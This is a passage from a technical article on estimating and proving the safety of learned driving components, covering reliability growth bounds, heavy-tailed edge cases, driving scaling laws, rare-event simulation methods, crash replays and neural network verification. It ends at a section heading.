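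The fitted line may also be too optimistic. Most of the improvement came from the first two of the five repairs. The last three divided the failure rate by only about 1.5 each, and at that pace the program would need about 65 more repairs instead of 17. Six data points are too few to show which estimate is right. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) gives a more recent example of the same difficulty. A standard model fitted to 14 days of a published failure history shows failures arriving faster and faster over those days. Extended to day 21, the same curve starts to flatten at about day 14.6, just after the data end. Both calculations are correct, but the data give no evidence that failures will slow down. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for counting such turning points on 200 simulated histories of a difficult type. It gave a definite answer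 for 22 of them, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

### A bound on the faults that remain

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to avoid extrapolating from past failures. Suppose that a program starts with K faults and that engineers repair each one the first time it causes a failure. Call the amount of use so far the exposure, T. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of not having shown itself yet, so on average it still contributes

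λ × e^(−λT)

to the program's failure rate. A fault with a high rate contributes little, because it has almost certainly come to light. One with a very low rate also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies between them. The derivative of the expression is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and at that point the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. No fault can contribute more than this, so all K together give

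expected failure rate ≤ K/(eT)

A program that starts with 100 faults and runs for a million hours will therefore fail at most 3.7 × 10^-5 times per hour on average. To guarantee 10^-9 failures per hour this way, it would have to run for 37 billion hours. Each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as many hours of operation, so the tenfold rule also follows from the stated assumptions.

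The bound is moderately pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have the same failure rate, 1/T. If their rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, later derived a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. They had earlier checked the original bound against an experiment with three programs containing a total of 31 distinct faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound required. They already knew the number of faults in those programs, but for a new program it has to be estimated.

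The theory also assumes that a repair leaves other faults unchanged, that conditions of use stay the same, and that one failure is enough to get a fault repaired. Occasional violations of these assumptions matter little in the long run. For instance, a new fault introduced by a bad repair obeys the same bound, with time measured from that repair. If engineers need to see d failures before they can correct a fault, the bound becomes d times higher. All three assumptions fit learned components poorly. Retraining a component or moving it to a new city may reset the starting time for much of its behaviour. Developers also cannot always correct a learned error by adding a few examples of it.

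A more basic problem is that K has to be finite. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the opposite extreme, a program with infinitely many faults, each infinitely unlikely to matter. Engineers could repair such a program forever without lowering its failure rate. Driving on public roads may lie between the two cases.

### Heavy tails

Driving produces many surprises because familiar things combine in unusual ways, as Phil Koopman explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). A car should stop at a stop sign and then continue, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". There are far more combinations than objects, and most are too rare to appear in any training set. Koopman's team tested an early detector that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing,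 apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

When many kinds of event, each very rare, together make up much of the risk, the risk has a heavy tail. A simple example shows what this does to repair. Suppose that the most common kind of surprise occurs c times per mile and the i-th most common kind occurs c/i² times per mile, with no end to the list. Suppose also that developers correct each kind perfectly as soon as a car meets it. After T miles, the cars have probably met every kind whose rate is above 1/T, which means those up to about i = √(cT). The rates of all the remaining kinds add up to roughly

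c ÷ √(cT) = √(c/T)

An exact calculation, which allows for chance in what the cars encounter, gives 0.89 times this value. Because of the square root, developers need a hundred times the exposure to make unseen surprises ten times rarer.

If the most common surprise occurs once in 1,000 miles, a new fleet meets some kind of surprise about every 600 miles. After a million miles, it has met about 56 kinds and meets a new one every 36,000 miles, nearly a sixtyfold improvement. The next tenfold improvement, to one in 360,000 miles, comes at 100 million miles, and the one after that comes at 10 billion.

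The exponent 2 in c/i² is only an illustration. If the rates fall as i^−s instead, a tenfold reduction takes 10^(s/(s−1)) times the exposure, which depends heavily on s.

| Rate of the i-th kind falls as | Exposure needed for tenfold fewer unseen surprises |
|---|---|
| i^−3 | 32 times |
| i^−2 | 100 times |
| i^−1.5 | 1,000 times |
| i^−1.2 | 1,000,000 times |

In 2018, Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety with a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. Cars would also have to cope with novelty and notice when something has surprised them. The failure rate in the example above never quite stops falling, so "ceiling" is a slight exaggeration. But a real ceiling would appear if new kinds of surprise arose as fast as developers dealt with old ones, and vehicles, road layouts and local habits do keep changing.

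Such a ceiling could be hard to notice. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, uses a model in which early failures die away, leaving a constant failure rate. The average failure rate to date, which is total failures divided by total time, keeps falling long after real improvement has stopped because the early failures are averaged over more and more time.

Koopman thinks that developers need to catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk, but not every one. Koopman estimates that reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, companies rely on remote human assistants.

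### Scaling laws for driving

Repairing failures one at a time leaves out generalisation. A component that has learned from many crossing pedestrians may cope with one unlike any of them, and more data or a larger model may make this more likely. Researchers describe such gains with scaling laws, in which the error falls as a power of some resource C, such as the number of training examples or the amount of computation:

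error ∝ C^(−a)

A tenfold cut in error then takes 10^(1/a) times as much of the resource, which is 100 times as much if a is 0.5 and 10,000 times as much if a is 0.25.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied scaling at Waymo using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models to predict from five seconds of traffic how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million adjustable weights, and the largest computing budget was at most a few hundred times the smallest. For a computing budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so a tenfold increase in budget calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a budget between model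 size and data, but they don't measure how fast failures fall as the budget grows.

The prediction error fell as a power of the computing budget, but the formula fitted significantly better once Baniodeh and colleagues added a constant, a level below which the error would never go. They suspect that the constant comes from the limited data, overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of each scene that the models received, though it may also reflect the unpredictability of some of what drivers and pedestrians do. Using extra computation in the car to generate more possible futures for each scene also improved a model's predictions, but beyond a certain point a larger model made better use of the same computation.

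Predicting recorded driving is an open-loop test, because the predictions do not affect what happens. In a closed-loop test, the component drives, usually in a simulator, and its choices change what it sees next. Baniodeh and colleagues ran their models through simulated 30-second scenarios and counted a failure whenever the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computation increased, failures again fell towards a constant. They warn that the range of computing budgets they tested was too narrow to establish a power law for failures.

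These failures are hard to connect with accidents. Many may be harmless dawdling, and the researchers chose scenarios that were interesting and varied, so the count can't be converted into failures per mile. Data on this scale also contains almost no serious crashes. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash in the 5.6 million miles that the recordings cover. A 30-second segment covers about a tenth of a mile, so a random sample would need roughly 50 million segments to include one such crash on average.

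*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes, found less agreement between the two kinds of test. The researchers trained a system to plan a path directly from camera and laser-scanner data, using between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples of human driving. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the planned path and the human's path was proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.188, so ten times the data cut the error by about 35%. If the trend continued, cutting the error tenfold would take about 200,000 times the data, or some 800 billion examples starting from 4 million.

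Closed-loop test scores did not follow such a law. Navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data, but safety scores rose quickly at first and slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the planned path is nearly right, matching the human's path slightly more closely makes no difference to safety in most scenes. The remaining improvement depends on situations that are scarce in the data.

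The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Waymo counts straying from the human driver's progress as a failure, so its failure rate should fall as its models get better at imitating human drivers, while Zheng and colleagues scored safety separately. Their closed-loop test also had only 100 scenes, which were not fully matched to the open-loop ones. By the rule of three, even zero failures in 100 scenes would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 3% per scene. Neither study measured failure rates near those that matter on the road, so predicting fatal crashes from either curve would mean extrapolating across many powers of ten.

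### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that the rarity of dangerous situations interferes with training, whether or not the risk has a heavy tail. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights and applies the average. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, then with batches of 512, the size used in the Waymo study, only about one batch in 2,000 will contain such an example. The other batches add noise without teaching the model anything about danger.

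Liu and Feng measure this by the variance of the average correction, which reflects how much it fluctuates from batch to batch. They compare the ordinary average with one that sets the contribution of every harmless example to zero. If dangerous examples make up a share 10^−r of the data, the ordinary average has at least 10^r times the variance. When one example in a million is dangerous, that is a factor of at least a million. Averaging over n times as many examples divides the variance by n, so training would need about a million times as many examples to get an equally precise correction. Standard methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but in safety-critical driving tasks the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

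The theorem assumes that harmless examples cancel out on average and that dangerous ones require corrections of about the same size as the rest. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold best at the start of training. Later, a model handles ordinary traffic well and needs only small corrections there, while a dangerous case that it gets wrong may produce a large one. The penalty would then be less than a million, but the model still has to encounter a dangerous example before it can learn from it. Such examples become rarer as the model improves, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations.

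### Targeted data, practice in simulation and generalisation

All these calculations assume that developers use driving data as it comes, but developers can also search for rare situations. Raising the share of dangerous examples from one in a million to one in a thousand would reduce Liu and Feng's penalty from a million to a thousand. Zheng and colleagues tested a modest version of this by adding examples of two types of side-road scenario that their system handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Doubling the examples cut the path error in those scenarios by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

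These gains correspond to exponents of about 0.15 to 0.29, similar to the 0.188 for data in general. The advantage is that doubling a rare type took only a few hundred or a few thousand extra examples, whereas doubling the whole data set would have taken millions. But even at the best of these exponents, a tenfold cut in error would take about 3,000 times as many examples of that type. The method also requires knowing which types are weak.

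Developers find or create suitable examples in several ways. Tesla has proposed comparing what human drivers do with what its software would have done, and saving the cases where they differ. Other developers generate dangerous scenarios by computer. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) noted that the model must learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Developers can also use recordings of other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of watching other road users were worth two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own safety drivers, although all the observations came from Waymo's cars.

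Generalisation could in principle avoid this problem entirely. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. A new driver has almost certainly never practised avoiding a fatal crash, yet human drivers average nearly a hundred million miles per death. People draw on years of other experience when they drive, and Liu and Feng hope that models trained on large amounts of text and images could draw on that training in a similar way, though such models still produce made-up information.

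*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much driving models understand of the traffic around them. The dataset had about 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours of driving, none with traffic lights. A model that learned by imitating human drivers improved little after about 20,000 scenes. A second model learned by trial and error in a simulator, where a single scene can supply many different experiences. It collided much less often than the first after training on at most 10,000 scenes. This somewhat supports practice in simulation, but only for everyday traffic.

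The researchers then trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to read out where it predicted nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, they often recognised the dangerous vehicle too late, a failure that good average scores had hidden. Removing other vehicles at random, which should make driving easier, made the models drive worse, so they were evidently relying on some vehicles irrelevant to the task. When the researchers replaced a model's mistaken prediction with the correct one, its planned path usually became safer, which showed that the models could plan around a danger if they recognised it in time.

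Targeted training can also fail on a well-known case. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in WIRED about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, which are neither rare nor hard to film. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network does everything from camera image to steering, because developers then struggle to work out which new examples would correct a fault. That is a guess based on one case, but if it is right, developers may see the same failure many times before they correct it, and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound rises in proportion to that number.

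## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Dangerous situations are too rare on the road for developers to train or test a component well there. A simulator can produce them on demand, without risk to anyone. It models the component's surroundings, such as other vehicles, weather and sensor readings, and updates them after each decision the component makes. Developers can run thousands of these closed-loop tests at once.

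*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three uses for tests in simulation: finding conditions that make a system fail, finding the most likely ones, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding failures helps developers repair them, but only an estimate of the probability can support a claimed failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that a search can almost always reach some failure, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to react. A list of a hundred simulated crashes therefore doesn't show how safe the car is.

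### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation. Testers draw the conditions of each run at random from a model of ordinary use, then divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the number of runs, N, that this takes. If a failure has a small probability p per run, and the testers want a typical error of δ as a fraction of p, then

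N ≈ 1/(p × δ²)

Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes 1/(10^-6 × 0.01), or 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. RAND's figure of 96 deaths for estimating a death rate to within 20% comes from the same arithmetic, because the 20% is a 95% margin, which is about twice the typical error.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the result as a rule that estimating a probability of 10^-r with a 10% error takes 10^(r+2) runs. Each additional nine therefore takes ten times as many runs, just as it takes ten times as much driving on the road. If a run takes a minute, 1,000 computers would need 70 days for the 100 million runs required to estimate a one-in-a-million probability, and 190 years for a one-in-a-billion probability.

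A major advantage of plain simulation is that its accuracy depends only on the number of runs and the failure probability, so testers don't need to know where the failures lie or how many kinds there are. Faster methods lose some of this advantage.

### Importance sampling

Testers can see more failures if they make dangerous conditions more common in simulation and then correct the estimate. Suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes violently on one simulated trip in 100,000, and that the vehicle under test crashes one time in ten when this happens. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. If the testers make the violent braking happen on half of all trips, one trip in 20 ends in a crash. Because the braking is now 50,000 times as common, they count each crash as one 50,000th of a crash, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. The estimate is accurate to about 10% after about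 1,900 runs, compared with 100 million runs if the braking is left at its normal rate.

This is importance sampling, and its general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over all failing runs

Here x stands for all the chance events in a run. Its probability is f(x) in ordinary use and q(x) under the altered conditions, which statisticians call the proposal. The run's weight is f(x)/q(x). The ideal proposal would generate only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Beck and Zuev show that a single run would then give the exact failure rate, but testers would have to know that rate already to construct the proposal.

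The estimate will be too low if the proposal misses some of the failures. Suppose that the component also hits every pedestrian who is carrying a large mirror, and that such a pedestrian steps into the road on one trip in 100,000. The true crash rate is then 11 in a million. If the altered simulation never includes a pedestrian with a mirror, the estimate settles at one in a million, and further runs make that wrong figure look more precise.

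A proposal that includes these pedestrians too rarely is hardly better. If they appear in one run in a million, a test of 1,900 runs will almost certainly contain none. If a test does contain one, the crash has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about one in 190, nearly 500 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

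A common safeguard is to leave some runs unaltered. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a 2026 method that does this. A simple statistical model, updated as results come in, estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Testers concentrate on conditions near that boundary but keep a share of ordinary runs, then calculate an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. In simulations of a car following a braking vehicle and of a drone holding its height, the method gave tighter limits than plain simulation.

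If half the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure cannot inflate the estimate as badly as in the example. But the ordinary runs add little chance of finding such a failure. In a test of 1,900 runs, the 950 ordinary ones would have only a 1% chance of including a pedestrian with a mirror.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common events. Testers choose a score for how close each run comes to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. They start with 5,400 random runs and set a cut-off that keeps the tenth with the smallest gaps. They copy these runs and vary what happens next to build a new set of 5,400, all at least as dangerous as the cut-off. They then set a stricter cut-off that keeps the most dangerous tenth of the new set, and repeat the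 process. If the sixth cut-off is a collision, its estimated probability is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million.

The number 5,400 comes from the formula for plain simulation. Estimating a probability of 0.1 from n runs gives a relative variance (the square of the relative error) of 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. The relative variances of six independent stages add up to about 54/n. A 10% error means a relative variance of 0.01, so each stage needs 5,400 runs, or 32,400 in total. The same calculation gives the number of runs needed for other failure probabilities.

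| Failure probability per run | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 100,000 runs | 8,100 runs |
| 10^-6 | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 10^-9 | 100 billion | 72,900 |
| 10^-12 | 100 trillion | 129,600 |

Going from six nines to nine takes 1,000 times as many runs with plain simulation but only 2.25 times as many with splitting. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) shows that equal stages are best and that many small stages are better than a few large ones. By its formula, replacing only the least dangerous run at each step reduces the six-nines total to about 20,000 runs, not counting the work of sorting them.

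In the ideal case, testers can draw fresh, independent runs from all those that pass a given cut-off. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption a severe limitation in practice. Real testers have to vary the runs they already have, and the variations resemble one another, so 5,400 runs contain less information than 5,400 independent runs would. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that no version of the method can have a lower variance than the ideal case.

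How well splitting works also depends on the score. Scoring runs by the gap between car and pedestrian works well if near misses lead gradually to collisions, as when a car brakes a little later each time. It is little help when a detector overlooks a pedestrian only if the pedestrian's coat matches the wall behind, because passing close to someone in a different coat brings the search no closer to that failure.

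### A comparison on six test problems

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with a new one, neural bridge sampling. The new method also proceeds in stages, but it makes dangerous runs gradually more likely instead of imposing a cut-off. It uses the slope of the safety score to move towards more dangerous runs, and a neural network to make successive stages overlap more. Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of runs on each problem, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated every estimate ten times. They obtained the true failure rates from very long plain simulations, with 50 million runs for the rocket and the hill-climbing car.

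| Simulated system | Failure probability | Error, plain simulation | Error, splitting | Error, neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusty wind | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First racing program | about 2.5 × 10^-5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing program | about 9.5 × 10^-6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The table gives their results as typical errors relative to the true rate. Their own method had the smallest error in every test, including those on a second rocket and an artificial problem. Splitting was very accurate for the rocket but less accurate than plain simulation for the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupied a thin, irregular region that the variations explored poorly. A mathematical proof had already verified that car's neural-network controller for every starting position in a range,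 but only when the car started at rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight initial speed.

The two racing programs use deep neural networks to steer from camera images. Their average scores were nearly the same (903 and 899), but the first failed catastrophically about 2.6 times as often as the second. Ordinary testing would probably have rated them equal. The "true" failure rates are themselves rough, because a run took up to a minute and Sinha and colleagues could do only two million, which produced about 50 failures of the first program and 19 of the second. The errors for the racing programs therefore include only the scatter between repeated estimates. All these failure rates are far higher than those that matter in aviation, where nobody could run plain simulation for long enough to check an estimate.

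### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Road traffic is harder to alter than wind, because a crash can depend on what many drivers do over several minutes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to alter the traffic. Most of the simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At chosen moments, the network gives one vehicle a probability of making a hostile move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. For each move that vehicle makes at those moments, the simulator divides the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability under the network. The product of these ratios over a run is the run's weight.

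The network learned by trial and error. Dangerous events are very rare in ordinary traffic, so Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless time steps, over 99% of the total, from its training data and joined the rest together. This is a practical way to deal with the curse of rarity described earlier.

The basic test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, plain simulation needed 190 million runs, while simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Speed-ups were similar at a simulated German roundabout and about 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips. These figures exclude the work of training the network, but the same network also made testing a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation, without retraining.

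The trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times as common, from 1.6 in ten million runs to 3.2 in a thousand. It reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2,000, because the weights varied widely from crash to crash and the estimate therefore required nearly 300 crashes, compared with about 30 in plain simulation. Feng and colleagues also found an example of under-coverage. When they trained the network on traffic that it had generated itself, crashes became steadily more frequent, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

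The researchers then drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with simulated vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million with ordinary simulated traffic. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from this comparison.

### Adaptive stress testing

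A developer who mainly wants to know what to repair can skip the weights and search for failures directly. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of chance events in the simulator and favours those that earn a high reward. The program earns a large reward for causing a failure. If it doesn't cause one, it receives a penalty that grows with how far it was from doing so. It also loses points for improbable events, so it tends to find plausible failures. The method needs no knowledge of how the tested system works inside, so it suits learned components.

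Lee and colleagues used the search on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a way to cause such a near-collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Plain simulation with the same computing time on a laptop found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

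Some of the near-collisions happened only with very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the system's advice before obeying it. One type revealed a real weakness in how the aircraft coordinated. They settled in pairs who should climb and who should descend, so when three aircraft met, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and stayed at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

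The 18% is not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome. The method calculates a likelihood for each path it finds, but the failure rate depends on all the paths that end in failure, including those it never finds. If a search finds no failure, either none is possible from that starting position or the search missed one.

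Comparisons of ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace, show the difference between finding failures and estimating how likely they are. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, then searched again with the roles reversed. They found 28 failing paths for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how much safer ACAS X is. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory estimated that with plain simulations. In the largest, of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%. Plain simulation was practical because the encounters were already hazardous enough for failures to be fairly common.

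Most early tests of these methods on driving used simple academic software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with adaptive stress testing and with a newer method that generates failures using a diffusion model, a kind of network often used to make images. Both methods found failures where plain simulation found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise that the failures shared, which could help engineers trace a group of crashes to one cause.

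### From found failures to a collision rate

The American self-driving truck company Kodiak searches for failures in simulation and uses the results to estimate risk. Its search tool, BreakPoint, adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software and adjusts those errors to provoke a collision. The results feed a probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, written for the company, explains that the assessment splits driving into scenarios and estimates how often a truck meets each one, how likely a collision then is, and how severe it would be. Kodiak multiplies each scenario's frequency by its collision probability and adds the results to get an expected collision rate, which it compares with that of human drivers.

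In Smith's example, BreakPoint took minutes to find that the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that a truck would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to meet that situation once. Avoiding that much driving is useful, but the situation is still far more common than a fatal crash, which human drivers have about once in 100 million miles. Kodiak is describing its own method and reports neither a collision rate nor a margin of error, so outsiders can't judge how rare a failure the method can find.

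The sum also depends on which scenarios are listed. Smith says the assessment counts missing evidence against the truck, which is the right principle. But if the risk has a heavy tail, much of it lies in scenarios nobody has listed, and assessors have to choose an allowance for those largely by judgement.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021 Waymo published simulations testing whether its software would have avoided 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Engineers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before each impact, then replaced one of the drivers with the software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In 39 others it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another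 vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, since a car that stops at red lights avoids any crash that began with running one. In 2022 Waymo tested the responding role more fairly by comparing its software with a model of an ideal human driver, who is sober and never looks away from the hazard. Few real drivers are that attentive, so the benchmark is demanding. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

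Replays of this kind can't give a failure rate. By the rule of three, even 52 successes out of 52 support only a claim of fewer than 6 failures per 100 such situations. The replayed crashes also all happened to human drivers, so they include no examples of mistakes that only software would make, such as braking hard on a clear road because of a reflection.

### How well the simulator matches the world

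All the margins of error so far cover only sampling error. If real drivers cut in three times as often as simulated ones, and cutting in causes most crashes, the true crash rate will be nearly three times the estimate, however many runs the testers make. Sinha and colleagues warn that a difference between simulated and real distributions of conditions could lead to overconfidence. DNV likewise makes its guarantees conditional on a faithful simulator and a correct model of ordinary use.

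The simplifications can be large. In the ACAS X simulations, pilots always obeyed the system exactly, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones, and the sensors had no noise. Some simplifications made the system look worse than it is. For instance, the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so sudden dangerous manoeuvres are probably even rarer in reality than in the simulations.

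Feng and colleagues modelled the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather, roadworks or other conditions. On the test tracks, the surrounding vehicles existed only in software, so the tests measured how the car behaves in traffic but revealed little about how well it detects other vehicles. The speed-up also compares one simulation with another. In their basic highway test, the simulated car crashed about once in 1.6 million miles, about a third of the crash rate they quote for average American drivers. This does not show that the car was three times as safe, because the human figure includes crashes in rain, at junctions and in other conditions that the simulation left out.

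Comparisons between two systems in the same simulator are usually more trustworthy than estimates of absolute failure rates, since many of the simulator's errors affect both systems alike. But if one system depends more heavily on its cameras, a simulator with perfect images will bias the comparison in that system's favour.

Developers increasingly train simulators on recorded driving. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2025, generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers change the weather, the road layout or the positions of other vehicles. Such a simulator can test a vehicle's perception system, which simple traffic models can't do. But its training data, like other driving data, contains few crashes, so it is likely to be least accurate in the situations for which testers need it most, such as skidding cars and panicking pedestrians. Even when the video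 looks realistic, the simulator may produce events more or less often than they happen on real roads.

The direct way to check a simulator is to use it to predict the crash rate of a particular software version, then compare the prediction with the rate on the road. Going by RAND's estimates of the mileage needed, a large fleet can do this for minor crashes but hardly for fatal ones. For fatal crashes, developers would have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for minor crashes is also accurate for high-speed collisions, which depend on different behaviour and physics.

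## Mathematical proof about neural networks

A mathematical proof covers every input in a defined set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested, whereas a search in simulation can miss failures. The proof therefore supports a claim of zero failures within that set. Finding such proofs for neural networks is called verification.

### Bounding a small network

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the output should have. A program called a verifier tries either to prove that every allowed input leads to an output with that property or to find a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

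Networks consist of many simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by learned weights, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

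h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is y = h₂ − h₁, and the property to prove is that y is never negative.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₂. The output must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the lower bound combines the smallest h₂, which occurs only when both inputs are 0, with the largest h₁, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.

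A verifier can do better by splitting a unit into its two cases. The sum inside h₂ is never negative, so h₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no split. For h₁ there are two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

The output is never negative in either case, which completes the proof.

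The number of splits grows quickly in larger networks, so verifiers first tighten the bounds with methods that take less computation. Between −1 and 1, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing h₁ with that line gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. This improves on the bound of −1 without splitting, but not by enough to avoid the split in this example. Most leading verifiers pass such linear bounds from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

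### Why the exact problem is hard

Every unit that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

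Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not C" as 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. With m clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the output equal m. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

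The proof must also restrict each input x to 0 or 1, which it can do by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero. The expression in the published proof mistakenly allows x = 0.5 as well, but the conclusion holds with this correction. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier.

### The collision-avoidance networks
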